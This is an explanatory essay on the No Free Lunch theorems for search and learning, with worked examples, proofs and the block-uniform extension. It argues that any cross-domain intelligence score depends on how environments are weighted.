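# No Free Lunch theorems and why intelligence measures must favor some environments

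## What does a score of general intelligence add up?

The No Free Lunch theorems are mathematical results about optimization, the search for the best among many options. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best known of them in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It states that every search method has the same average performance if all possible problems count equally. Measuring general intelligence raises a closely related issue, because a score combines results from many tasks and the total depends on how much each task counts.

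### Problems and optimizers

Suppose a pharmacist has three drug mixtures and wants to find one that works. Tests are slow and expensive, so the pharmacist runs them one at a time and hopes to need only a few. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses drug design as its example of this kind of task, and the vocabulary here mostly follows that paper.

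The search space is the finite set of things the pharmacist could test, here the three mixtures. Each mixture has a value, which in the simplest version is 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. A *problem*, or objective function, assigns a value to every point in the search space. In the problem "0, 0, 1", for example, only the third mixture works. Three mixtures with two possible values give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 problems, and the pharmacist does not know which is the real one. In general, the number of problems is the number of values raised to the power of the number of points, so it grows very quickly. Twenty mixtures with grades from 1 to 10 give 10^20 problems.

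An *optimizer* is a rule that uses the points and values seen so far to pick the next unvisited point. Testing the mixtures in the order 1, 2, 3 is one optimizer, and testing them in the order 3, 2, 1 is another. An optimizer can also respond to earlier results, for example by testing mixture 2 first, then mixture 3 if mixture 2 works or mixture 1 if it fails. Standard methods such as hill climbing, which looks for improvements among the neighbors of the current point, are also optimizers.

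The word "unvisited" needs justifying, since many real programs return to points they have already tried. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct points. If tests are free of error, testing the same mixture again yields nothing new, and a program could avoid the repeat by keeping a record. Actual drug trials are noisy, but the definition ignores this noise.

An optimizer's *result vector* lists the values it has seen on a problem, in the order it saw them. On the problem "0, 0, 1", the optimizer that tests the mixtures in order gets (0, 0, 1), and the one that tests them in reverse gets (1, 0, 0). The reactive rule tests mixture 2, then 1, then 3, and also gets (0, 0, 1).

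A *performance measure* turns a result vector into a number. A natural choice is the best value after two tests, which is 1 for the reverse optimizer and 0 for the other two. Everitt and colleagues prefer "optimisation time", the number of tests an optimizer needs to find the maximum. Lower is better, and on this problem the three optimizers need 3, 1 and 3 tests. Both measures depend only on the values found and their order. The definition excludes running time, so two optimizers can tie on every performance measure even if one takes a second to choose its next point and the other takes an hour.

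These numbers concern a single problem, and the pharmacist does not know which of the eight problems is the real one. Wolpert and Macready therefore use a probability distribution over problems. It gives each problem a share, and the shares, which sum to 1, form a *weighting*. To get an optimizer's average performance, we multiply its performance on each problem by that problem's share and add the results. Read as a probability, the weighting is a prior, which expresses how likely each problem is before any test. Practitioners often adopt a weighting without writing it down. For example, someone who runs the same program on every route-planning problem of a certain size is treating the differences between those problems as irrelevant, or at least as differences the program could not exploit.

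### Agents, environments and rewards

Picking items from a fixed list is a narrow kind of task. For chess, driving or conversation, researchers use a broader framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007) describe this framework in *Universal Intelligence* for the purpose of measuring intelligence.

An *agent* and an *environment* take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Formally, the agent is a rule that uses the whole history so far to choose the next action, possibly at random. The environment is the same type of rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict what is inside either of them, so a person pressing keys also counts as an agent.

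Rewards give an agent a way to learn its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one, and a dog or a simple program couldn't understand a goal explained in words. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, compare the reward signal to training an animal with treats. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick. Similarly, the agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it. A complete description of an environment therefore includes the goal, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test of an agent.

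Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round someone tosses both coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins the coins, a reward of 1 (one dollar), and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right in half of the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that keeps guessing one head does half as well as an agent that notices the bias and switches to two.

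The search for a drug also fits this framework. The action is choosing a mixture, the observation is the mixture's value, and the reward can be based on whatever performance measure the pharmacist uses. Optimization problems are therefore one family of environments.

An agent's performance in a single environment summarizes the rewards it collects there, and whoever builds the measure must decide how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on, so which agent performed better depends on how the rewards are weighted. From here on, performance means one number between 0 and 1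 for each agent and environment, assuming the weights have already been chosen.

### From an informal idea to a sum

Legg and Hutter looked at ten definitions of intelligence, nearly all from individual psychologists, and picked out what they had in common: an individual interacts with an outside world, succeeds or fails at something there, and has to learn because it doesn't fully know the world in advance. They summarized these features by saying that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

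Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, similarly defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A bee can't build a dam and a beaver can't build a hive, but a human who watches them can learn to build both. The word "efficient" adds a condition missing from Legg and Hutter's sentence by relating what an agent achieves to the time and resources it uses.

Both formulas require success in many places, and neither specifies how to combine the successes. The usual method is a weighted sum:

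S(agent) = Σ w(e) × V(agent, e), summed over all environments e

A *cross-domain score* is a weighted average of an agent's performance across environments, the sum of w(e) × V(agent, e) over environments e. V(agent, e) is the agent's performance in environment e, and w(e) is that environment's weight. The weights are zero or positive and sum to 1. The score has the same form as the pharmacist's average over problems, with agents in place of optimizers and environments in place of problems. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives this formula for the average case and lists two other common ways to combine results, which use only the agent's worst result or only its best.

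He also warns that if one task has results from 0 to 1 and another has results from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the sum whatever the official weights are. The testing company Artificial Analysis faces this problem in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited score for language models. One component is an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. Those two constants work like a weight. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, each additional rating point would move the index twice as much.

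### Two agents, two environments

A small example shows how much can depend on the weights. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. Agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the first environment has weight w, the second has weight 1 − w, and the totals are:

- S(A) = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w
- S(B) = 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w

A ranks higher when 0.3 + 0.6w > 0.6 − 0.1w, which simplifies to 0.7w > 0.3. This requires the first environment to have more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%.

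| Weight of first environment | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.57 | B |
| 3/7 | 0.557 | 0.557 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 | A |

The agents are the same in every row. A claim that A is more intelligent than B depends on both the agents and a decision about the environments.

Weights affect the ranking only when each agent beats the other in some environment. If A had done better in both environments, it would have come out ahead under every weighting. With a long and varied list of environments, though, each agent usually wins somewhere, because specialists tend to win in their own field. Legg and Hutter observe that human intelligence tests have the same difficulty, because different cultures emphasize different abilities. They call the problem of how to weight performance in different areas "fundamental".

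### The appeal of equal weights

The obvious way to avoid an argument about weights is to give every environment the same weight. Equal weights seem to need no justification, unlike weights that favor some environments over others. The principle of indifference, a well-known rule of probability, also supports equal weights, because it treats all outcomes as equally likely when no evidence favors any of them, as with the faces of a die.

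In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score adds up results on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, mathematics, long-term memory storage and speed. They gave each ability a weight of 10% to "prioritize breadth". GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

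In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage earns 9 points from the two abilities, as many as a system with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds thinks the two failures are very different, because a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something that general intelligence requires. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, describing their weights as "one of many possible configurations" and recommending that all ten results be published next to the total.

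Whether or not memory matters more than speed, an equally weighted score also depends on how someone chose to divide abilities into a list. The ten abilities include memory storage, where GPT-5 earned 0 of 10 points, and memory retrieval, where it earned 4 of 10. If the list had instead combined these as equal halves of a single ability called long-term memory, each of the nine remaining abilities would count for a ninth of the total, and GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 61% with no change in what the model can do. Changing the list can also reverse a ranking. If a tester splits the second environment of the earlier example into two versions on which each agent scores as before, each of the three environments gets a third of the weight. The first environment's share is then below 3/7, so B overtakes A.

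Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives an equal 25% to each of four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), but the nine tests within them carry from 5% to 15%. One knowledge-work test with 91 tasks counts for 15%, and another with 657 tasks counts for 5%. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had reweighted the index toward agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps. The change is a judgment about which tasks matter, though it may well be a sensible response to how people now use these models.

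Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, but they conclude that some must still weigh more than others. There are infinitely many such environments, so if each had the same weight above zero, however small, the weights of enough of them would add up to more than the allowed total of 1.

A finite search space does not have this obstacle. The pharmacist's eight problems are a complete list for three mixtures and two values, with none merged or split. Each can have a weight of exactly 1/8, so no kind of problem is judged to matter more. This weighting seems to have the strongest claim to being neutral. But is it neutral, and can a score that uses it still distinguish a good optimizer from a bad one?

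## What does the No Free Lunch theorem say, and why is it true?

If a score gives each of the pharmacist's eight problems the same weight, every optimizer gets the same average, whatever performance measure the pharmacist picks, so the score can't be used to distinguish a good optimizer from a bad one. Wolpert and Macready proved this for search spaces of any finite size, but the case of three mixtures is small enough to check by hand.

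### Eight problems and two optimizers

The table shows the results that two of the pharmacist's optimizers get on every problem. The fixed-order optimizer tests mixtures 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The adaptive one starts with mixture 2, then tests mixture 3 after a success or mixture 1 after a failure. The last two columns give the number of working mixtures each optimizer finds in its first two tests.

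| Problem (mixtures 1, 2, 3) | Result vector, fixed order | Result vector, adaptive | Found in two tests, fixed order | Found in two tests, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
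| 1, 1, 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Each optimizer gets each of the eight possible result vectors exactly once. The optimizers differ only in which problem gives which vector. A performance measure depends only on the result vector, so applying it to each column gives the same eight numbers in a different order, and the averages must be equal.

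For example, both optimizers find a working mixture within two tests on six of the eight problems, failing only on "0, 0, 0" and "0, 0, 1". If all problems are equally likely, each has a 3/4 chance of success. The reverse optimizer, which tests in the order 3, 2, 1, fails only on "0, 0, 0" and "1, 0, 0", so its chance is also 3/4.

Reacting to results helps on some problems but hurts just as much on others. On "0, 1, 1", the adaptive optimizer finds two working mixtures in two tests, while the fixed-order optimizer finds one. On "1, 1, 0", the same reaction leads the adaptive optimizer away from mixture 1, so it finds one fewer working mixture. Over all eight problems, each optimizer finds eight working mixtures in its first two tests, an average of one per problem.

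### The theorem and a proof by counting

Let X be the search space and Y the set of possible values, with sizes |X| and |Y|, and let m be the number of tests so far. Theorem 1 in Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper states that for any two optimizers a and b, any m, and any result vector y of m values,

Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b), summed over all problems f

Here P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that optimizer a gets the vector y in its first m tests on problem f. The sum covers all |Y|^|X| problems. If an optimizer makes no random choices, this probability is always 0 or 1, so each side of the equation counts the problems on which an optimizer gets y. For such optimizers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) states the theorem more simply, saying that a and b get y on equally many problems.

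The theorem assumes that X and Y are finite, that repeated tests of the same point don't count, and that performance depends only on the values in the result vector.

To prove the theorem, we choose any optimizer and any vector y = (y₁, …, yₘ), then follow the optimizer step by step to count the problems on which it produces y.

1. Before the first test the optimizer has seen nothing, so it starts at the same point x₁ on every problem. It sees y₁ there only on the problems with f(x₁) = y₁.
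2. On all of those problems the optimizer has now seen the same thing, so it moves to the same second point x₂. Only the problems with f(x₂) = y₂ stay in the running.
3. After m steps, the remaining problems are the ones that have m particular values at m different points. Nothing restricts the other |X| − m points, and each of them can have any of |Y| values.

So exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) problems produce the vector y. The optimizer's strategy determines which m points the requirements apply to, but not how many requirements there are, so this count is the same for every optimizer.

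With three mixtures, two values and two tests, the formula gives 2^(3−2) = 2. This matches the table, where exactly two entries in each column begin with (0, 0), two with (0, 1), two with (1, 0) and two with (1, 1). With twenty mixtures and grades from 1 to 10, any particular vector of five grades comes from 10^15 of the 10^20 problems, no matter how the optimizer chooses its five mixtures.

The theorem also holds for optimizers that make random choices. Such an optimizer is equivalent to one that picks a deterministic strategy at random before it starts, and every deterministic strategy has the same count. The theorem therefore covers blind search, which picks its next point at random and ignores everything it has seen.

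Wolpert and Macready's own proof of Theorem 1 uses induction on m and needs more bookkeeping. Their intuition is that summing over all problems guarantees that an optimizer's past performance has no bearing on its future performance. They also prove a second theorem for problems that change between tests. Optimizers still tie from the second test on, provided that every possible way of changing counts equally.

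The theorem applies to the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for any performance measure and any score k, all optimizers reach exactly k on the same number of problems. They therefore also have the same median, best and worst results over the full set of problems.

### Why hill climbing gains nothing

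Suppose the goal is to find a high value. A hill climber examines the neighbors of its current point and moves to the highest one. A hill descender moves to the lowest instead. Wolpert and Macready point out that the two methods perform equally well on average over all problems, although one would expect the climber to do better. Blind search also performs as well as either of them.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the reason with a problem created by rolling a die once for each point and writing down the results. Every list of rolls is equally likely, so this is the same as giving all problems equal weight. Knowing that point 7 has a high value doesn't help predict the value of point 8, because that value came from a separate roll. Hill climbing depends on high values having high neighbors. For every problem in which they do, the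 full set also contains versions with the same values scattered at random, and versions in which the best point is surrounded by the worst ones.

The common level at which all optimizers tie isn't especially low. The chance that m tests include at least one top value is 1 − (1 − 1/|Y|)^m. With ten grades, this is about 41% after five tests and 65% after ten, because a problem whose values are assigned at random has many top grades. Wolpert and Macready recommend this kind of calculation as a benchmark. If an optimizer's best value so far improves no faster than this on a real problem, the optimizer is doing no better than it would on a problem picked at random and is hardly well suited to the task.

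The tie also means that if one optimizer does better on some of the problems, it does worse by the same amount on the rest. In the table, on the four problems in which mixture 1 works, the fixed-order optimizer finds six working mixtures and the adaptive optimizer finds five. On the other four problems, the fixed-order optimizer finds two and the adaptive optimizer finds three.

Strauss and Balasubramanian write in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, that anyone who demonstrates a better algorithm on selected tests has in effect proved that it is worse on average on all other problems. The arithmetic is correct, but the average loss can be extremely small, and it matters only to someone who expects to meet those other problems. Suppose an optimizer beats its rival by 0.1 on each of 100 benchmark problems, a total lead of 10. If there are 10^20 problems in all, its average loss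 on the rest is only about 10^−19 per problem.

### What the theorem leaves out

Each condition excludes something that can make one optimizer better than another in practice.

Suppose a forgetful optimizer tests mixture 1 twice. If the repeat counted as a second test, the optimizer would find a working mixture on only four of the eight problems, a chance of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the others. Programs that repeat tests are therefore worse under equal weights, but the theorem doesn't count repeated tests, so it leaves out this difference.

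The theorem also leaves out running time. Computational complexity theory studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. In *On the Futility of Blind Search*, Culberson rederives several No Free Lunch results with adversary arguments, in which an imagined opponent chooses each value only when the optimizer requests it. He argues that the theorems restrict what one can claim for evolutionary algorithms (search methods modeled on natural selection) much less than the standard conjectures of complexity theory do.

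The theorem also assumes that the optimizer works on a black box. It can evaluate points but has no access to the formula or data behind their values. Someone planning a delivery route, by contrast, usually has a map and can rule out thousands of routes at once because they all begin with the same long detour. Methods that evaluate partial solutions in this way, such as branch and bound, fall outside Wolpert and Macready's definition of an optimizer.

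Optimization on a computer meets the requirement of finiteness, because a computer stores every number in a limited number of bits, typically 32 or 64. But much of the mathematics of optimization concerns functions on a continuous range, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, where the tie mostly disappears. Alabert and colleagues found two kinds of random function on this interval for which all optimizers still tie. The first kind has a single random value everywhere. The second has an independent random value at each point, as with the die rolls, which makes it so jagged that it could hardly describe anything real. Once they required mild regularity and a finite variance, only the constant functions were left.

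*From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on the automated design of algorithms, cites continuous optimization as a clear case where the theorem does not apply. The theorem fails there more because of the regularity requirement than because there are infinitely many points, as the example with independent values shows. If a programmer approximates a continuous function by a grid of a billion points, the search space is finite, and algorithms would again tie on average if every function on that grid counted equally.

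### The same result for prediction

The theorem has a counterpart in supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labeled examples to label new cases. Here the unknown function assigns the correct label to every possible input. A learner gets the labels of m inputs, its training data, and predicts the rest. Its error is the fraction of unseen inputs it labels incorrectly.

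*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version of the theorem: if all functions are equally likely, every learner has an average error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels this is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

The proof is again a count. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions agree with the training data. For any unseen input, these functions divide evenly among the possible labels, with |Y|^(|X|−m−1) functions for each label. The learner's guess depends only on the training data, so it is the same for all of these functions. It is therefore right for 1/|Y| of them and wrong for the remaining (|Y| − 1)/|Y|. This holds for every unseen input and any training data, so it also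 holds for the average.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and none right in the last, for an average error of 1/2.

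A numerical example by Ebtekar and colleagues makes the result harder to accept. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Nearly everyone would guess that f(0) = 0, assuming that f(x) = x. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after dividing by 19 fits the three data points equally well and gives f(0) = 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0). If all these functions count equally, any guess, including 0, is wrong 18 times out of 19.

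As in the search theorem, the equality holds only when the score excludes cases the learner has already seen, which a lookup table could answer. A learner that remembers the six bowls already tried makes no mistakes on them, so its average error over all eight kinds is 1/8. A learner that forgot everything and guessed blindly would have an average error of 1/2.

Unlike the search theorem, the learning theorem also depends on how one scores mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may fail for measures other than the count of right and wrong answers. Suppose the labels are grades of 1, 2 or 3, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the correct grade. A learner who always guesses 2 has an average penalty of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. One who always guesses 1 has an average penalty of (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3. Guessing the middle grade gives a lower average penalty, even though all functions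 still count equally and neither learner has found any pattern in the data.

### Forerunners

The learning theorem came before the search theorem, and the central idea is much older than both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it at least to the logician George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, we can learn nothing about the next ball from those already drawn. They also name Satosi Watanabe's 1969 "theorem of the ugly duckling" as a precursor. According to that theorem, any two different objects share the same number of properties if every conceivable property counts, so an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does. Both results treat all possibilities alike, which removes the basis for a distinction that seems obvious.

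In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Martin Sewell's reference website, *No Free Lunch Theorems*, lists this work and later papers by Schaffer and Wolpert as increasingly rigorous demonstrations that learning without a bias is futile.

In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), Wolpert proved that pure reasoning cannot justify the belief that a hypothesis which fits the training data will also do well on other data. Anyone who relies on this belief is making an assumption about the physical universe. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), Schaffer presented a version of the result as a conservation law like those in physics, in which better-than-chance performance in some learning situations requires an equal amount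 of worse-than-chance performance in others.

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao and colleagues (1995) agreed that the law was true but objected that it adds up performance over all possible functions, regardless of how probable each one is. They considered such a sum relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

Wolpert published the full learning theorems in 1996 and credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. Wolpert and Macready had already presented the search theorem in a 1995 Santa Fe Institute working paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*. The journal version followed in 1997 and had more than 10,000 citations by summer 2020.

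### Performance as alignment

Many optimizers work well in practice, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Wolpert and Macready resolve this with a formula that holds for any weighting of problems:

P(y | m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, a) × P(f), summed over all problems f

P(f) is the weight of problem f, and the left side is the overall probability that optimizer a gets the result vector y. Average performance has the same form, with the optimizer's performance on f in place of the first factor. Such a sum, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, is called an *inner product*. Here one list describes only how the optimizer behaves on each problem, and the other describes only which problems the world presents. Average performance is good when the large entries of the two lists occur in the same places.

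For the pharmacist, each list has eight entries. If success means finding a working mixture in two tests, and the problems are in the same order as in the table, the lists are:

- fixed order: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- reverse order: 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

With equal weights of 1/8, both optimizers have a 6/8 chance of success. Now suppose the problem "0, 0, 1" has a weight of 30% and the other seven have 10% each. The fixed-order optimizer fails on two problems, with weights of 10% and 30%, so its chance of success is 60%. The reverse optimizer fails on two problems with weights of 10% each, so its chance is 80%. If "1, 0, 0" has the 30% weight instead, the fixed-order optimizer's chance is 80% and the reverse optimizer's is 60%.

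The formula can also be read geometrically, with each list as an arrow in a space that has one dimension per problem, here eight. By the theorem, every deterministic optimizer's list has exactly six 1s, so all the arrows have the same length and make an angle of 30 degrees with the diagonal, the direction that treats all problems alike. The arrows therefore lie on a cone around the diagonal. Equal weights point along the diagonal, which is equally close to every arrow. Most weightings that point elsewhere are closer to some arrows than to others, and the optimizers with the closest arrows have the highest average. But some unequal weightings still give every optimizer the same average. Extra weight on "0, 0, 0", for example, favors no optimizer, because they all fail on that problem.

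Wolpert and Macready's example is the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have spent decades on it, and Wolpert and Macready think this work has produced algorithms aligned with the kinds of maps the researchers care about. No one has written down that weighting of maps. Wolpert and Macready concede that it is often difficult to state a plausible weighting for a task, and also to work out the best optimizer for that weighting.

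They also warn that knowing that the weights are unequal doesn't help by itself. A pharmacist who learns that one of the eight problems is three times as likely as each of the others, but not which one, has no more reason than before to choose the reverse order over the fixed one. To justify a choice of optimizer, the pharmacist must know what the structure is and choose one that uses it.

This is close to what Wolpert now regards as the main lesson. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says of the theorems that "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating" a uniform distribution over problems. He treats equal weights as a mathematical tool for comparing optimizers and for deriving results about unequal weights. An optimizer that beats blind search on some set of problems must lose to it by the same total on the rest, whatever weighting the real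 world has. The 1997 paper also assumed that practitioners never face a uniform weighting.

But Wolpert's earlier writing went further. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the 1996 paper as calling uniform distributions "the average case", because learners also perform equally well on average over all possible weightings. They also quote it as placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a learner is better than random. They reply that averaging over weightings requires choosing how much each one counts, so the same objection applies to that choice. In their view, Wolpert has to justify a uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

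I find their reply convincing as far as the claim of equivalence goes.

A weaker statement holds without any weighting. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Likewise, the pharmacist's reverse-order optimizer finds the working mixture sooner on "0, 0, 1", while the fixed-order optimizer finds it sooner on "1, 0, 0".

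## Which weightings of problems keep all optimizers equal, and which do not?

All optimizers tie exactly when problems that have the same values in different places have equal weight. Extra weight on "0, 0, 0" keeps the tie because rearranging its values leaves it unchanged. Extra weight on "0, 0, 1" gives the reverse optimizer an advantage over the fixed-order one, because "0, 1, 0" and "1, 0, 0" have the same values but don't get the extra weight.

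### Sets that contain every rearrangement

The simplest weighting gives every problem in a set the same weight and all other problems zero. The set is *closed under permutation* if every rearrangement of a member's values among the points gives a problem in the set. The three problems with exactly one working mixture form a closed set, but the set is no longer closed if "0, 1, 0" is removed.

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the sharpened No Free Lunch theorem. It states that all optimizers tie on a set of equally weighted problems, for every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. Wolpert and Macready's theorem is a special case, because the set of all problems meets this condition.

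Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, illustrate the condition with the 16 functions from two bits to one bit. The search space has four points (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each has the value 0 or 1. Here are the functions, sorted by how many 1s they contain:

| Number of 1s | Functions (values at 00, 01, 10, 11) | How many |
|---|---|---|
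| 0 | f0 = 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | f1 = 1000, f2 = 0100, f4 = 0010, f8 = 0001 | 4 |
| 2 | f3 = 1100, f5 = 1010, f6 = 0110, f9 = 1001, f10 = 0101, f12 = 0011 | 6 |
| 3 | f7 = 1110, f11 = 1101, f13 = 1011, f14 = 0111 | 4 |
| 4 | f15 = 1111 | 1 |

Rearranging a function's values can turn it into any other function in its row, but not into one from a different row. Each row is a *block*, a group of functions that have the same values in different places. A closed set must consist of whole blocks. The set {f1, f2, f4, f8} is closed, and it stays closed if we add f0. The set {f1, f2, f3, f4, f8} is not closed, because it contains f3 but none of the other five functions with two 1s.

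Suppose the goal is to find a 1 on the first test. On {f1, f2, f4, f8}, an optimizer succeeds on one of the four functions wherever it starts. If f3 is added, an optimizer that starts at 00 succeeds on two of the five functions (f1 and f3), while one that starts at 11 succeeds only on f8.

When optimizers tie, we can calculate how long they take on average. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests until the first success as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where n of the |X| points are optimal and every arrangement is equally likely. For example, a pharmacist with twenty mixtures needs 10.5 tests on average if one mixture works, and 5.25 if three work.

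### Weightings that treat rearrangements alike

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to arbitrary weightings. They proved that all optimizers tie for every performance measure if and only if the weighting is *block uniform*, meaning that any two problems in the same block have the same weight, though different blocks can have different weights. Matthew Streeter derived the same result independently, and McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, also lists English among its discoverers.

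*Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) mentions closure and block uniformity as separate assumptions. Block uniformity alone is enough to keep all optimizers equal if the weighting covers all problems, because leaving a problem out of a set is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

We can see why block uniform weights produce a tie by considering an optimizer that tests every point on each problem in a single block.

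1. Each run produces a result vector that contains the block's values in some order.
2. Two different problems never produce the same vector. While the values match, the optimizer visits the same points, so two identical vectors would mean that the problems agree everywhere.
3. The block has exactly as many problems as there are distinct orders of its values. Every optimizer therefore produces each order exactly once.
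4. If all problems in the block have the same weight, each order has the same probability for every optimizer.

The same is true of shorter runs, because their result vectors are the beginnings of the full ones. Since the optimizers tie on each block, they also tie on any weighted sum of blocks.

Conversely, suppose two problems in the same block have different weights. Igel and Toussaint construct two optimizers and a performance measure on which the optimizers' averages differ. In the pharmacist's case, let "0, 0, 1" have a weight of 30% and "1, 0, 0" a weight of 10%. The performance measure is 1 if the complete result vector is (0, 0, 1), and 0 otherwise. The fixed-order optimizer gets this vector only on "0, 0, 1", so its average is 0.3. The reverse optimizer gets it only on "1, 0, 0", so its average is 0.1. The same construction works for any two problems in a block, because a second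 testing order can always give the same results on one problem as the first order gives on the other.

Both of these optimizers test points in a fixed order, whatever the results. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever a free lunch exists, an optimizer of this kind can get one under some performance measure.

Some block uniform weightings are plausible descriptions of ignorance. Suppose each mixture independently has a 10% probability of working. Then "0, 0, 0" has a weight of 72.9%, each problem with one working mixture has 8.1%, each problem with two has 0.9%, and "1, 1, 1" has 0.1%. The weights differ widely between blocks, but all problems in the same block have equal weight.

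Independence isn't necessary either. If the pharmacist knows that exactly one mixture works but not which, the three possible problems each have a weight of 1/3. After two failures, the pharmacist knows that the third mixture works. So under block uniform weights, the pharmacist can learn whether the untested mixtures are likely to be mostly good or mostly bad, but never that one of them is a better choice than another. A weighting that favors simple problems isn't block uniform, because it gives an orderly arrangement of values more weight than a scrambled arrangement of the same values.

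### How rare is a tie?

A block is determined by how many points have each value, so the number of blocks is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). With four points and two values, this is C(5, 4) = 5, the number of rows in the table. A closed set contains all or none of each block, so there are 2^5 − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets. The 16 functions have 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 non-empty subsets, so 0.05% of them are closed.

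The share falls very quickly as the search space grows. With three input bits instead of two, there are eight points, 256 functions and nine blocks. Only 511 of about 10^77 subsets are closed, a share of roughly 4 × 10^−75. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, put the share far below 10^−170 in this case, which doesn't match their own formula, though either number is negligible.

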